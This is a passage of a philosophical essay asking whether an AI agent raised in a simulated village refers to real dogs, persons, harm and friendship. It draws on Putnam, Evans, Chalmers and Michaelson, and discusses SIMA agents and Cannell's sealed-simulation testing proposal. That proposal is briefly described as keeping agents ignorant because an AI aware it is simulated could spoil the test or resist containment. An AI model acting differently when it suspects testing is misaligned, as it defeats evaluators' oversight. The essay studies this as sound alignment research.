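Putnam would doubt that a frozen chain is good enough, for reasons that come from his example of the typewriter machine. The British logician Alan Turing suggested that a computer is conscious if people who converse with it by typing can't tell it from a person. Putnam adapts this into a test for reference, which a conversation partner passes if it talks about things like apples and steeples just as an ordinary English speaker would. He thinks this is an excellent test in practice, but that a machine could in principle pass it and refer to nothing.

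The machine lacks the two connections people have between words and the world. Putnam calls them *language entry rules*, which lead from experience to words, and *language exit rules*, which lead from words to action. Without them the machine's talk is only "syntactic play", and he thinks it refers no more than a record player does. It seems to refer because, by our convention, its words stand for apples, much as we see Churchill in the ant's line.

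Putnam admits that the machine differs from the ant because it is linked to apples through its programmers, who had seen them. The ant would have drawn the same line if Churchill had never lived, but in a world without apples the programmers presumably wouldn't have written the same program.

He gives two reasons for thinking this link isn't enough. The first is that the same machine could have existed without any apples, through an extremely unlikely coincidence. This seems to prove too much, since a similar coincidence could have produced any human speaker's brain, and nobody concludes that human speakers don't refer. The second reason, which he gives more weight, is that the machine is insensitive to apples and would talk the same way if they all vanished.

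The objection applies directly to scripted characters, whose authors are in the same position as the programmers. It applies almost as well to characters whose lines come from a language model, because they would keep complaining about harm even if all harm in the real world had stopped. The agent itself is better off than the machine because it has entry and exit rules. It says "fire" when it sees a fire, and it fetches water when it decides to. But as with the brains in a vat, those rules connect its words with simulated fire and simulated water. A frozen chain would have to make the words refer to something else without help from the agent's senses or actions.

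Taken literally, Putnam's standard is too strict. If all apples vanished while a sailor was at sea and had gone a month without news, he would still look forward to eating one until he reached port, but he would still be referring to apples. Unlike the machine, he has some way of finding out. A weaker requirement is that news of the thing must be able to reach the speaker and change what he says. This may also explain why Putnam thought he could refer to elms when the machine couldn't refer to apples. If disease had killed every elm on Earth, he would have learned of it from other people and begun to speak of elms in the past tense.

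### Izzy and his screen

Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with a thought experiment that seems to count against Putnam. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him write back using his brainwaves. He learns to use it, sends messages such as "Get me out of here!", and replies to people in fairly normal ways. He also mistakenly claims that the mathematician Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

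Izzy has never seen an apple and can't go out to buy one, so he seems to have neither entry nor exit rules for "apple". Mandelkern and Linzen attribute his ability to refer to the history of his words, so on their account his isolation doesn't affect whether he can refer. As in Kripke's Gödel example, a speaker with false beliefs about Peano can still refer to him through a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

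But Izzy has people to talk to as well as words with a history. If all apples vanished, somebody would tell him, and his questions about apples would change. If he asks to leave, somebody may let him out. Other people do for Izzy some of what eyes and hands do for the rest of us, so Putnam could agree that Izzy refers without taking back anything he said about the machine.

To separate the two explanations, we can change the example so that the screen shows only an archive of old writing and nobody ever replies. The words have the same history as before, but what Izzy says about apples no longer depends on what is happening to them. He probably doesn't refer by Putnam's standard, but he does on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, provided he still counts as a member of the community. That is harder to believe of someone nobody has ever spoken to, and it is difficult to be confident about the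 case. Mandelkern and Linzen report a similar distinction drawn by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who thinks externalism supports the view that chatbots refer, but not the view that plain language models do.

Live conversation can therefore supply the sensitivity that Putnam found missing, but only if what speakers say has a lasting effect on the agent. Somebody types to Putnam's machine too, but he assumes that it would carry on in the same way whatever happened to apples. An agent with a text channel would have to remember what outside speakers told it and believe them. So if Putnam is right about sensitivity, semantic deference to outside speakers requires some epistemic deference as well.

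The topic of conversation also matters. If human teachers stay in character and discuss only barns and winter stores, they pass on only village news, and what the agent says about harm won't vary with harm outside the simulation. The word "person" is a partial exception because the teachers are themselves persons. If all real people disappeared, the avatars would stand still and the tablet in the square would stay blank.

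### Sealing the world

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell wants information to flow out of the simulated world but very little to flow in. He thinks an AI that had learned from much of the internet could be hard to contain, and that one that knew it was in a simulation could spoil the test. His plan relies heavily on keeping the agents ignorant, even of the words "computation" and "simulation". Einstein or John von Neumann raised in a village around 400 BCE, he says, would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. He sees little risk in letting the public watch such a world like television. He considers human players riskier because they bring their own motives, but he allows that some careful participation may be useful or even necessary to get the first populations of agents started.

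By Putnam's standard, an agent in a perfectly sealed simulation cannot refer to the outside world. Even the weaker version of the standard requires that outside events be able to change what the speaker says, and a perfect seal prevents this. When the designers let in an outside speaker to talk about the real world, the conversation improves the agent's chances of referring to that world but also weakens the seal.

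If a word's history is enough for it to refer, the designers have more options, because they can teach the agent its words first and end its contact with human speakers afterwards. The words they need most are also old, since people wrote about harm, help and persons for thousands of years before anyone wrote about computers. A village library of ancient books would give the agent value words that have long been used for real people, without any modern knowledge.

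Cannell has a separate reason to be careful about such books. An agent that expects a god to judge it has a selfish motive for behaving well, so its designers would learn less from its good behavior. He therefore wants worlds without divine judgment, which would exclude much ancient literature, though he finds encouraging exceptions in Greek philosophy and Confucianism. Avatars create the same problem, because agents might well form a religion around visitors who arrive from nowhere, know more than anyone else and explain what harm is. Cannell himself half-jokingly describes the avatars' guidance of the first agents as "divine intervention".

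The missing vocabulary also limits what human teachers can correct. A teacher may suspect that the agent's word "person" is true only of things like the villagers. She can't explain the problem without telling the agent that the villagers are simulated, and it has no word for that. If she waits until the agent leaves the village, it will already have used the word there for years.

### How agents in virtual worlds learn language now

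Developers of current agents mostly don't face this conflict, because they aren't trying to keep human knowledge out. SIMA 2, for example, is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Its developers started from a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which had already learned from a vast amount of human text and images. They then trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky* (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). SIMA 2 therefore learned words before it encountered a virtual world, the opposite order from the agent in the village.

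Most of the gameplay data came from people. Some played freely and afterwards described what they had been doing. Others worked in pairs, with a "Setter" watching the game and giving live instructions to a "Solver", who controlled the character. The SIMA Team wanted the pairs so that the language would cause the actions, which a description added later can't do. A Gemini model then added examples of reasoning and dialogue, which human gameplay doesn't directly contain.

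In one experiment, the SIMA Team had Gemini take over the teaching too. They put the agent into *ASKA*, a Viking survival game it had never trained on, where one Gemini model set tasks and another scored videos of its attempts. Without any human demonstrations of the game, the agent became good enough to build a shelter within an hour when people gave it instructions, which the original SIMA 2 couldn't do. Because its teacher was a language model, the chain from these new lessons to human speakers ran through Gemini's training data.

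The earlier SIMA 1 is closer to the agent in the village. Its language training began from scratch, so its vocabulary came only from the players' annotations, and it learned those words entirely from game scenes. It did badly in new worlds. In *ASKA* it struggled to apply "campfire", a word from its training, to a campfire that looked different. In *Minecraft*, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 1 could do only two of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 2 could do 26. SIMA 2 could also navigate photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. When a user told it to go to the house colored like a ripe tomato, it correctly interpreted this as the red one. It also followed instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English, so much of its understanding of words must have come from Gemini.

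These are tests of recognition, and recognizing a thing isn't the same as referring to it. SIMA 1 may have referred to campfires but failed to spot one, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognize one. SIMA 2 would have done just as well if its word "campfire" had referred to campfire-like shapes on a screen. The experiments are better evidence about entry and exit rules. Without gameplay training, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in the training environments, despite some effort by the SIMA Team to prompt them well. They had plenty of words but could do little with them in a game. The training connected those words with seeing and acting, but only in simulated environments.

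Newer world models could make it easier to do without human speakers. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a successor to Genie 3 whose characters can talk with the user and with each other. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), nobody records or scripts this dialogue in advance. Google DeepMind suggests that agents like SIMA could learn new skills in such worlds. If its researchers combined this with the teaching method from *ASKA*, AI models would supply the villagers' conversation, the agent's instructions and its scores, and no person would need to say anything to the agent. However lively the villagers might seem, the chain from their words to real things would still be frozen. Nobody could raise an agent there yet, because Genie 4 supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that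 its scenes stay consistent for at most two minutes.

SIMA 1 also suggests that the first premise is too weak. People taught it its whole vocabulary, so the premise was true of it, or very nearly. But those people were playing games at the time. A player who says "go to the campfire" means a simulated campfire, and a player who says he harmed three villagers doesn't mean that he harmed real people. An agent could therefore learn all its value words from outside speakers who were using them for simulated things.

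## When the agent's experience and its teachers' meaning diverge

Izzy, who knew the world only through a text screen, had never met anything that looked like an apple but wasn't one, so his word "apple" had nothing but real apples to refer to. An agent raised in a simulation has met many such lookalikes. Suppose it has fed and trained thousands of simulated dogs in the village. Its human teachers, who write to it through a text channel, have real dogs at home and mean real dogs when they say "dog". When the agent says "dogs need food", does it mean the simulated dogs or the real ones?

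### Four answers

The agent's word "dog" might refer to real dogs, to simulated dogs or to both, or there might be no determinate answer. The same problem arises for "food", and the simplest assumption is that the answer is the same for both words, though it might not be. If "dog" referred to real dogs and "food" only to simulated scraps, then "dogs need food" would be false, because no real dog needs simulated scraps.

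In a careful simulation the sentence is true on all four answers, since real dogs starve without food and the designers have programmed village dogs to do the same. But if the designers simplified the simulation so that village dogs eat but don't need food, whether the sentence is true depends on which answer is correct. Nobody in the village has discovered that the dogs can live without food, because no dog there has gone unfed for long enough.

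| What "dog" refers to | What "dogs need food" means | Is it true if village dogs eat only for show? |
|---|---|---|
| Real dogs | Real dogs need real food | Yes |
| Simulated dogs | Simulated dogs need simulated food | No |
| Both | Dogs of either sort need their own sort of food | No, because it fails for the simulated ones |
| No determinate answer | Partly that real dogs need real food, partly that simulated dogs need simulated food | Neither true nor false |

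The argument that the agent's word "dog" refers to real dogs is that the agent has joined a conversation that was already about them. Plenty of children learn "elephant" from picture books and stuffed toys before they ever see a real one, but nobody thinks their word refers to toys. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a child soon learns that a picture is a picture *of* something, and adults help by explaining that real elephants are much bigger. The agent doesn't know that village dogs imitate anything, and its teachers can't tell it without revealing that the village is a simulation.

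This answer also has the odd consequence that, if "dog" refers only to real dogs, the agent has been wrong every time it pointed at something in the village and said "that's a dog". The same goes for its trees, fires and loaves of bread. Having human teachers would make the agent mostly wrong about its surroundings, whereas Putnam's brains in a vat, which had no outside speakers, were mostly right about theirs. We can avoid this conclusion if we take the agent's remarks loosely, as we do when a visitor to a sculpture garden says "that's a horse".

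The case that the agent's word "dog" refers to simulated dogs comes from Putnam's theory of samples. If the word is true of whatever is the same kind of thing as the dogs the agent learned it with, then it is true only of simulated dogs. It would be true of real dogs too if its meaning were broad enough to cover both, as the meaning of "chess" is. A game of chess on a screen is as much a game of chess as one on a board, so an agent that had only ever played on a screen could still talk about games in the park.

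The main tool for the remaining answer comes from the American philosopher Hartry Field. He argued in 1973 that sometimes there is no fact of the matter about which of two things a term refers to, and that the term then *partially refers* to both. His example, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, was the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity distinguishes a body's rest mass, which is the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Newtonians believed that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is strictly true only of relativistic mass. The two quantities are almost equal at the speeds they could measure, so nothing they said or did favored one over the other.

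A natural way to assess a sentence with such a word is to try each candidate. The sentence is true if it is true on both, false if it is false on both, and neither if it is true on one and false on the other. "Dogs need food" is therefore true in the careful simulation and neither true nor false in the careless one.

Partial reference to both sorts of dog is different from having a word that covers both. Suppose the agent points to a village dog and says "that's a dog". The remark is true if the word covers both sorts. But if the word partially refers to each, the remark is neither true nor false, because it would be true if "dog" meant simulated dogs and false if it meant real ones. Partial reference would be worrying for a value word such as "person", because there would be no fact about whether hospital patients were persons in the agent's sense. An agent that later decided they weren't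 persons wouldn't be misusing its word.

### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

The agent's sincere intention to use "dog" as its teachers do may not decide between these answers. A defender of the deference argument might say that this intention ensures that the agent refers to what its teachers refer to, but a case that the British philosopher Gareth Evans described in 1973 casts doubt on this. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) retells the case in a slightly simplified form.

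Until the 13th century, "Madagascar" was the name of a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and took it up, intending to use it for whatever they used it for. He also came to believe, wrongly, that the place was an island. His *Travels* spread the name and the mistake together, and European mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labeled it "Madagascar". Around 1500, the wind blew the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course, and he came upon a large island roughly where his map showed one. He and his crew called it Madagascar. Everyone now uses the name for the island. (In reality, Dias's crew first called the island Saint Lawrence, and it got its present name some time later.)

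Nobody in this story decided to change what the name referred to. Polo thought he was following local use, and his readers thought they were following Polo. *Proper name change* (1998) explains that, on Kripke's picture, an unbroken chain of speakers runs from us through Polo to the mainland, so the name should still refer to the mainland.

Kripke knew of the problem and sketched a reply, leaving the details for later work. He suggested that present speakers' intention to refer to an island overrides the distant link to the original use, because we use names to communicate with the people around us. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that Polo always intended to follow other speakers and was just confused about what they were referring to. They also point out that a present intention often doesn't override a name's established reference. Kripke himself held that if someone sees Jones in the distance,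 mistakes him for Smith and says "Smith is smoking a pipe", the name "Smith" still refers to Smith. A single mistake like this doesn't change what a name refers to, so whether the reference changes probably depends on how many people use the name for the new thing and for how long.

The agent may sincerely intend to mean by "dog" what its teachers mean, as Polo intended to mean by "Madagascar" what the sailors meant. But for years, the agent and all the villagers use "dog" every day for the simulated dogs in the village. If mistaken use can gradually shift the name "Madagascar" from a coast to an island, it could presumably also shift "dog" from real dogs to simulated ones, despite the agent's intention.

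This makes Kripke's Gödel example less reassuring than it seemed. People whose beliefs fit Schmidt better still refer to Gödel, yet the reference of "Madagascar" moved. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) explains the difference by distinguishing *de re* from *de dicto* beliefs and intentions. Roughly, a de re belief is about a particular thing the believer has in mind, as when a sailor thinks "that island is green". A de dicto belief is about whatever fits a description, as when a student thinks "whoever proved this theorem was clever". Someone who has read a little about Gödel usually has no de re beliefs about Schmidt. The sailors had many about the island, and the agent has many about village dogs, so the agent is more like the sailors than like the student.

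In Evans's own solution, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it (*Evans*, University of Washington lecture notes). The source is whatever caused speakers to have the information, even if the information fits something else better. "Madagascar" names the island because the island is the source of most of what people now believe about Madagascar.

Another of Evans's examples closely resembles the agent's situation. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later, a stranger arrives and lives as a hermit over the hill. The old people mistake the hermit for Turnip and call him by that name. The younger people pick up the name, and the old people die. If the old people passed on little about the original Turnip, the hermit becomes the dominant source of what everyone believes about "Turnip", and the name becomes his. But if they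 told many stories about Turnip's youth, the name may still belong to the man who left. In that case, if the younger people learned the full facts, they would admit that the man over the hill isn't Turnip after all.

The agent's teachers are like the old people, its village dogs are like the hermit, and real dogs are like the man who left. So how much the teachers say about real dogs would matter a great deal. Years of talk about breeds, vets, arthritic spaniels and a particular terrier might outweigh the agent's thousands of encounters with village dogs, but a few remarks through the text channel hardly would.

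The Turnip case also suggests that the designers could test what the agent's word refers to by telling it the truth and seeing how it responds. If it said "so those things in the village weren't dogs after all", that would be some evidence that its word referred to real dogs. If it said "so dogs are made of software", much as people once learned that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, that would be evidence that its word referred to village dogs. Either response would be weak evidence, since the agent might be deciding how to use the word from then on rather than revealing what it had meant before.

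The designers modeled the village dogs on real ones, perhaps from film of real dogs running and begging, and this favors real dogs as the referent. If the agent learns that dogs wag their tails when somebody comes home, it ultimately believes this because real dogs do it. Real dogs might therefore be the dominant source of its general beliefs about dogs, while village dogs are the source of its particular ones, such as that the miller's dog limps. But Evans's theory is about names, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to a case where an imitation stands between the speaker and the source. Putnam would probably say that the connection to real dogs is too weak, as he did of the connection to apples through programmers who had seen them.

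### Which world a mind's words are about

Chalmers has argued that a mind's history determines which world its words are about. In *The Matrix*, a 1999 film, most people live in a computer simulation without knowing it. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) holds that someone who has always lived in such a simulation has mostly true beliefs, although viewers usually suppose that these people are wrong about nearly everything. The hero, Neo, believes that he has hair. His real head is bald, but his belief is true because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which he has. Virtual hair is a pattern of bits that really exists in a computer, though it isn't hair in our sense.

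The result is different for someone who has recently entered a simulation. Chalmers imagines that somebody put him into one yesterday and that he now seems to be gambling in a Las Vegas casino. He is wrong to think he is in Las Vegas, because he is in a laboratory in Tucson and still uses "Las Vegas" to refer to the city in Nevada. He is still right that he was born in Sydney. Chalmers explains the contrast by saying that his conception of reality is "anchored to the reality in which I have lived most of my life".

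By this standard, a simulation-raised agent is like Neo, and its word "dog" refers to virtual dogs. Chalmers argues for this on the grounds that a simulation is one way for a world to be built. If physicists discovered a layer of computation beneath atoms, we would conclude that tables are stranger than we had thought, not that there are no tables. He thinks someone who had always lived in a simulation would be making the same sort of discovery if they found out. He doesn't rely on a causal theory of reference because he thinks such theories leave too much open, since a word can have rich causal connections and still refer to nothing. For example, many things in their laboratories prompted chemists to use the word "phlogiston", but there is no phlogiston.

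He applies this even to simplified simulations that include visible objects but no atoms. Their inhabitants correctly believe that there are tables, but they are wrong about what tables are made of. So if village dogs have no insides, the agent is right that there are dogs in the village but wrong if it believes they have hearts.

But Chalmers's case differs from the agent's because Neo's teachers grew up in the simulation too, so nobody was using "hair" for real hair when he learned the word. Chalmers doesn't discuss someone who spends a lifetime inside while exchanging letters with people outside. His argument is good evidence about an agent with no outside contact, but it leaves open whether outside speakers could make some of the agent's words refer to things outside the simulation.

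The phrase "most of my life" is also hard to apply to an AI. If the designers run the village a hundred times faster than real time, ten years there take about five weeks. It is then unclear whether the agent needs another five weeks in the hospital or another ten years before most of its life has been real. Chalmers contrasts the two extremes and sets aside people who move between worlds, so he gives no rule for the cases in between.

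His contrast suggests that it matters whether an agent learns words before or after it enters a simulated world. SIMA 2, which learned words before it played any games, is a little like the man in the virtual casino, whose words already referred to real things when he arrived. The comparison is imperfect because SIMA 2's underlying model never lived in the real world and had only text and pictures from it. Still, if Chalmers is right about anchoring, designers who want an agent's words to refer to real things should probably teach it those words before they put it in the village, which is the opposite of what Cannell's sealed worlds require.

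Hanley (2016) objects in *Skepticism revisited* that anchoring can't confine every word to one world. It works well for names, because "Tucson" leads back along a chain of speakers to a single city. But a word for a *kind* of thing also applies to instances the speaker has no connection with. Our word "city" is true of cities that nobody on Earth will ever hear of. Hanley imagines a brain in a vat in a Tucson laboratory that believes it isn't in a desert city. Its word "Tucson" may well refer to a virtual place. But if its words "desert" and "city" mean what ours do, its belief is at least arguably false, because the brain is in a desert city. He calls this predicament *semantic strangeness*. Similarly, if a guard dog is asleep beside the computer that runs the village, the agent may be wrong when it looks around an empty field and says there isn't a dog for miles.

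Whether this applies to "dog" depends on the sort of kind it names. Hanley suggests that Chalmers's semantically neutral words, such as "friend", name *functional* kinds, which depend on what a thing does. Words like "water" name *structural* kinds, which depend on what a thing is made of. "Dog" looks structural when the agent's human teachers use it, since even a convincing robot dog isn't a dog. But the agent may have learned something closer to "creature that barks, eats scraps and follows people about". Then its word would have applied to real dogs from the beginning, without help from its teachers, and the answer "both" would be correct. The agent still wouldn't mean quite what its teachers mean, because their word excludes the dogs in the village. That might be good enough for designers who mainly want the agent to recognize that real dogs count as dogs.

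Hanley also considers a way to defend the idea that words apply only to things in the world where they were learned, which is that every functional kind may be structural underneath. On this view, nothing is a city unless it is made of the right basic stuff, and people overlook this requirement because everything around them meets it. Hanley thinks the view raises new skeptical worries, since we might ourselves be living in a stack of simulations without knowing which level we are on. If the view is correct, almost all of the agent's words for ordinary things are true only of things made of bits, however broadly the agent seems to understand them.

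### After the agent leaves

Suppose the designers now connect the agent to the hospital, where on its first morning it sees a therapy dog and says "there's a dog". Is the agent right?

Burge discussed a similar question in 1988, and Michaelson gives a version of it about Olop, a hermit on Madagascar. One night, someone carries Olop, asleep, to an exact copy of the island on Twin Earth. Olop lives alone there for the rest of their life without noticing the difference. At first, Olop's name "Madagascar" still refers to the island on Earth, but after some time, perhaps a long time, it refers to the one on Twin Earth. Philosophers call this *slow switching*. If reference does switch this way, and the agent's word referred to village dogs when the agent left, then its first remark about the therapy dog is false, but a similar remark some years later may be true.

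Nobody has a precise account of how long a name takes to switch its reference. Michael Devitt, as Michaelson describes his view, thinks that each use of a name supports or undermines its existing reference, depending on what the thoughts behind it are about. When Dias cried out that he had found Madagascar, one of his thoughts involved the old name and another involved the island in front of him. Enough mixed uses like this eventually change what the name refers to. Michaelson compares this to a vote and objects that we would need to know how much weight to give old uses against new ones. He also dislikes the implication that Dias's crew, after months of navigating and discussing the island, were still saying false and irrelevant things about the mainland.

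Michaelson proposes instead that what a name refers to can depend partly on what happens later, as some other features of events do. For example, Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first instance of scat music only because other singers took it up afterwards. Similarly, Dias's cry began a new practice of using "Madagascar" for the island because people went on to use the name that way. His cry also belonged to the old practice, so the name referred to the island relative to the new practice and to the mainland relative to the old one. Until the old practice dies out or the speaker's attachment to it weakens, it is hard to say what the name refers to without specifying a practice.

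If Michaelson is right, the agent's first use of "dog" in the hospital refers to the therapy dog's kind relative to one practice and to village dogs relative to another. This is close to Field's partial reference. It would then be natural to say that there is no determinate answer to what a newly released agent's word refers to, even if the word had a definite reference before the agent left.

The switch might replace the agent's old concept or add a new one beside it. Replacement would make some of its true memories false. "I fed a dog every morning" was true in the village, but it is false if the agent's concept of a dog is now a concept of the animal. Adding a second concept keeps the memory true, but the agent could confuse the two concepts. Suppose village dogs that died always reappeared at dawn. The agent might reason that dogs that die come back at dawn, that the therapy dog is a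 dog, and that it will therefore come back at dawn if it dies. The first premise is true of village dogs and the second of real ones, so the argument is invalid, but the agent may not notice because it uses the same word for both.

The designers couldn't find out which dogs the agent means by asking it. Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that slow switching, in which someone is unknowingly moved back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth, makes it hard to see how people know their own thoughts. Such a person can't tell by reflection whether yesterday's thoughts were about water or about its twin. If he has forgotten nothing since then, it seems that he didn't know yesterday either. Burge replies that when someone thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the thought about his thinking uses the very concept he is thinking with, so it can't get the concept wrong. This may well save self-knowledge,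 but if the designers ask the agent what it means by "dog", it will still say "dogs", which will be true whichever dogs it means.

The agent might switch reference faster than Olop, who is alone. It can talk to nurses and patients about the therapy dog, so its surroundings and the people it talks to favor the same reference for the first time in its life. But it may have stopped learning. If the designers fix its learned connections when they release it, and it keeps no records that affect what it says later, then nearly all its information about dogs will always come from the village. On Evans's account, its word "dog" might then never change its reference.

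Olop and Dias switch because each mistakes the thing in front of them for the thing they have been talking about all along. A very capable agent that has learned what the village was, and can see that the therapy dog is something else, doesn't make that mistake. It can keep "dog" for the dogs it grew up with and call the new creatures "hospital dogs". Whether the reference of "dog" changes would then depend on how the agent decides to use the word. So slow switching is most likely to correct an agent's reference when the agent hasn't noticed the difference, and designers can't count on it when the agent has.

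### Borrowing from the future

If later use can affect reference, perhaps the agent's future use of words in the hospital could have fixed what they referred to while it was still in the village. Putnam's footnote about brains that will later meet trees lends some support to this idea. Designers might try to use it by telling the agent that it will one day meet dogs elsewhere, and having it use "dog" for whatever it will call "dog" there.

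The description depends on the agent's own later use of the word, which is what the designers were trying to settle. If the agent arrives at the hospital, decides that the therapy dog isn't a dog and never calls it one, the description doesn't apply to the therapy dog and the plan has failed. A description that relied on the teachers' use, such as "whatever my teachers call dogs", would avoid this circularity, but the agent would need some way to tell which of their uses to follow, because they have also called village dogs "dogs", at least loosely.

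Michaelson's theory doesn't require the agent to have any such description in mind, but it wouldn't place the start of reference very far back either. He considers whether our use of "Madagascar" for the island began with Polo, who had no way of thinking about the island, and concludes that it more likely began with Dias, who saw it. By the same reasoning, the agent would begin to refer to real dogs when it met one, not during its childhood. Michaelson also restricts his theory to names, and says that someone could accept it and still reject similar views about words for kinds. If such a view were true of "dog", tests in the village would be even less useful than they already seem, because some of the events that determine what the agent means wouldn't have happened yet.

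### Matching images

Robotics engineers face a more practical version of this problem. A robot that learns a task in simulation often fails at it in a real room, where things look different. In a 2024 study, Albert Yu and colleagues used descriptions in ordinary language to align simulated images with real ones. They wanted the robot to represent two images similarly if their descriptions were similar, even if one image came from a simulator and the other from a camera. The robot can then apply what it learned from simulated images to real ones.

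If designers did this with dogs, the agent might respond to the therapy dog and a village dog in the same way, calling both "dogs" and offering both a bowl of food. But this wouldn't show that its word was true of both. In 1750, Oscar would have responded to a glass of XYZ as he did to a glass of water, and would have called it "water". On Putnam's account he would have been wrong, because matching responses show what a speaker will apply a word to, not what the word is true of. All four answers are compatible with perfectly aligned images. If the agent's "dog" refers only to simulated dogs, for example, alignment has taught it to reliably misapply the word to real ones.

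Alignment could still help indirectly. Dias called the island "Madagascar" on sight because his map had prepared him to, and an agent with aligned representations would be just as ready to call the therapy dog a "dog". It could then talk about the dog with the nurses, and the word's reference could begin to shift from simulated dogs to real ones. But the alignment would last only until the agent had a reason to distinguish the two, such as learning that it grew up in a simulation.

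## Which value words need deference, and to whom

An agent that learns its village was software has a reason to deny that the therapy dog is a dog, because it seems to matter what dogs are made of. Many value words probably don't work like this. If they did, the agent could also conclude that the hospital contains no friends, no promises and no pain. The agent may not need to defer to anyone to use these words correctly, and deferring could even do some damage. It is also hard to say whom the agent should defer to on a word such as "fair". These differences matter for the third premise of the deference argument, which is that the community's value words refer to real things.

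### Words that carry over

On Chalmers's view, Neo's word "hair" refers to virtual hair, but words like "friend" and "action" can't shift their meanings as easily as "hair" and "Tucson" can. Neo's friends in the Matrix are therefore friends in exactly our sense of the word, provided they have minds. Most of the people Neo meets are humans in vats, so they qualify, but a character that is only a program qualifies only if computation is enough for consciousness.

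Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, uses a variation on Twin Earth to test whether a word's extension varies with the speaker's surroundings. He imagines two speakers whose minds function in the same way and who have the same experiences. The extension varies if they could use the word with different extensions without deferring to anyone. This is true of "water" but apparently not of "bachelor", "friend", "conscious", "cause" and "two". In *The Externalist and the Structuralist Responses To Skepticism*, Chalmers adds "deceive" to the words that don't vary. This would help designers who want an honest agent, because its word "deceive" would have meant deceiving people all along.

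His explanation is that we think of water as whatever looks a certain way or plays a certain part in our surroundings, and leave open what that thing is. Concepts of mind, cause and number don't leave this open, and "friend" is built from concepts of that kind. Very roughly, a friend is someone who knows you, likes you and wishes you well. This description doesn't require friends to be made of cells.

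The table below applies the distinction to eight value words. Chalmers discusses only "friend", so the other placements are inferences, and some are open to dispute.

| Word | Does its reference vary with the speaker's surroundings, if the speaker doesn't defer? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Belonging to a biological species |
| Food | Perhaps | Nourishing the eater, and possibly being made of the right stuff |
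| Pain | No, if the speaker knows pain from experience | How it feels |
| Harm | Only if "someone" or "worse off" does | Making someone worse off |
| Friend | No | Affection and goodwill between minds |
| Promise | No | One party's commitment to another |
| Consent | No, apart from detailed local rules | Willing agreement |
| Fair | Disputed | Depends on the theory of moral words |

"Human" is the clearest case for deference. Villagers may look and talk exactly like us, but they don't have human ancestors or human biology. If an agent learned "human" only from villagers, its word wouldn't apply to the hospital's patients. Deferring to outside speakers would fix this much as it fixes "elm", and the agent could defer to biologists.

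"Food" is harder to classify. If it means whatever nourishes the eater, it applies to a patient's soup even if the agent has never encountered real soup. But it may not apply to anything in the village. *The Virtual Isn’t Real* (2024) argues that virtual reality can trick the link between perception and action but cannot meet a body's need to eat and excrete. If food has to nourish a living body, the agent was wrong whenever it called something in the village "food", but it would be right to call the soup "food".

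Even "pain", which looks like the safest word on the list, may need deference. Mental concepts are among Chalmers's main examples of neutral ones, but his test compares speakers who have the same experiences, and an agent may never have felt pain. It may have learned the word by watching villagers cry out and clutch their burned hands, and may understand it as "whatever makes them do that". In the village, the cause might be a few lines of code. What the agent's word refers to would then depend on its surroundings, as with "water". The same problem could affect "friend" and every other word built from mental concepts. Deference might solve it, much as Kripke's blind man can use "light" for what other people see.

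To harm someone is roughly to make them worse off. "Make" is a causal notion, so its meaning should carry over from the simulation to the real world. Whether the meaning of "harm" also carries over depends on who counts as someone and what counts as worse off. A simplified simulated village can easily give the agent false beliefs about harm. If broken legs always heal by dawn in the village, the agent may think that breaking a real patient's leg does little harm. But this would be a mistake about legs, and the agent could correct it by believing what doctors say, without changing what it means by "harm".

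The New World's *Finding meaning in the virtual world* describes a scene from the 2021 film *Free Guy* in which two video game characters discover what they are, and one worries that nothing is real. The other answers that he is sitting with his best friend, trying to help him through a tough time, and that if this isn't real, he doesn't know what is. His answer is convincing because the film treats both characters as having minds. If they were only animated figures, there would be no friendship for the word "friend" to apply to.

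Promises don't seem to depend on what anything is made of either. Brey (2014) contrasts a virtual apple, which isn't an apple, with virtual chess games, money and insults, which may well be real. Promises belong in the second group. If the agent writes to its teacher that it will guard the grain store tonight, it has made a promise, even though the simulated grain isn't real grain.

At its core, consent means willingly agreeing to something, which is the same sort of act in a village or a hospital. But a hospital also has rules about how old a patient must be to consent to an operation and how much the surgeon must explain first. These rules differ between countries, and the agent could not learn them from its experience in the village. It should defer to local lawyers and doctors on these rules, even if it understood the basic idea of consent before it arrived.

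### What deference does to "friend"

Chalmers adds that these words are neutral only when speakers use them without semantic deference. He notes that almost any word, even "zero", can vary when people use it deferentially. If a pupil uses "zero" to mean whatever number other people call "zero", and they use it for the number one, then the pupil's word refers to one.

Chalmers doesn't apply the point to training an AI, but it seems to follow that deference has opposite effects on "human" and "friend". If an agent doesn't defer, what it means by "human" depends on the villagers it met. Deferring to outside speakers makes the meaning depend on their use instead, which is better. The meaning of "friend" doesn't depend on the agent's surroundings without deference, so deferring adds a dependence on how other people use the word.

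Suppose the inside speakers call every regular trading partner a "friend", whether or not the partners like each other. An agent that relies on its own understanding of friendship can object that many of these partners dislike each other. If the agent instead defers to the inside speakers, it will mean regular trading partners by "friend", and if it wants its friends to flourish, it will mostly promote trade.

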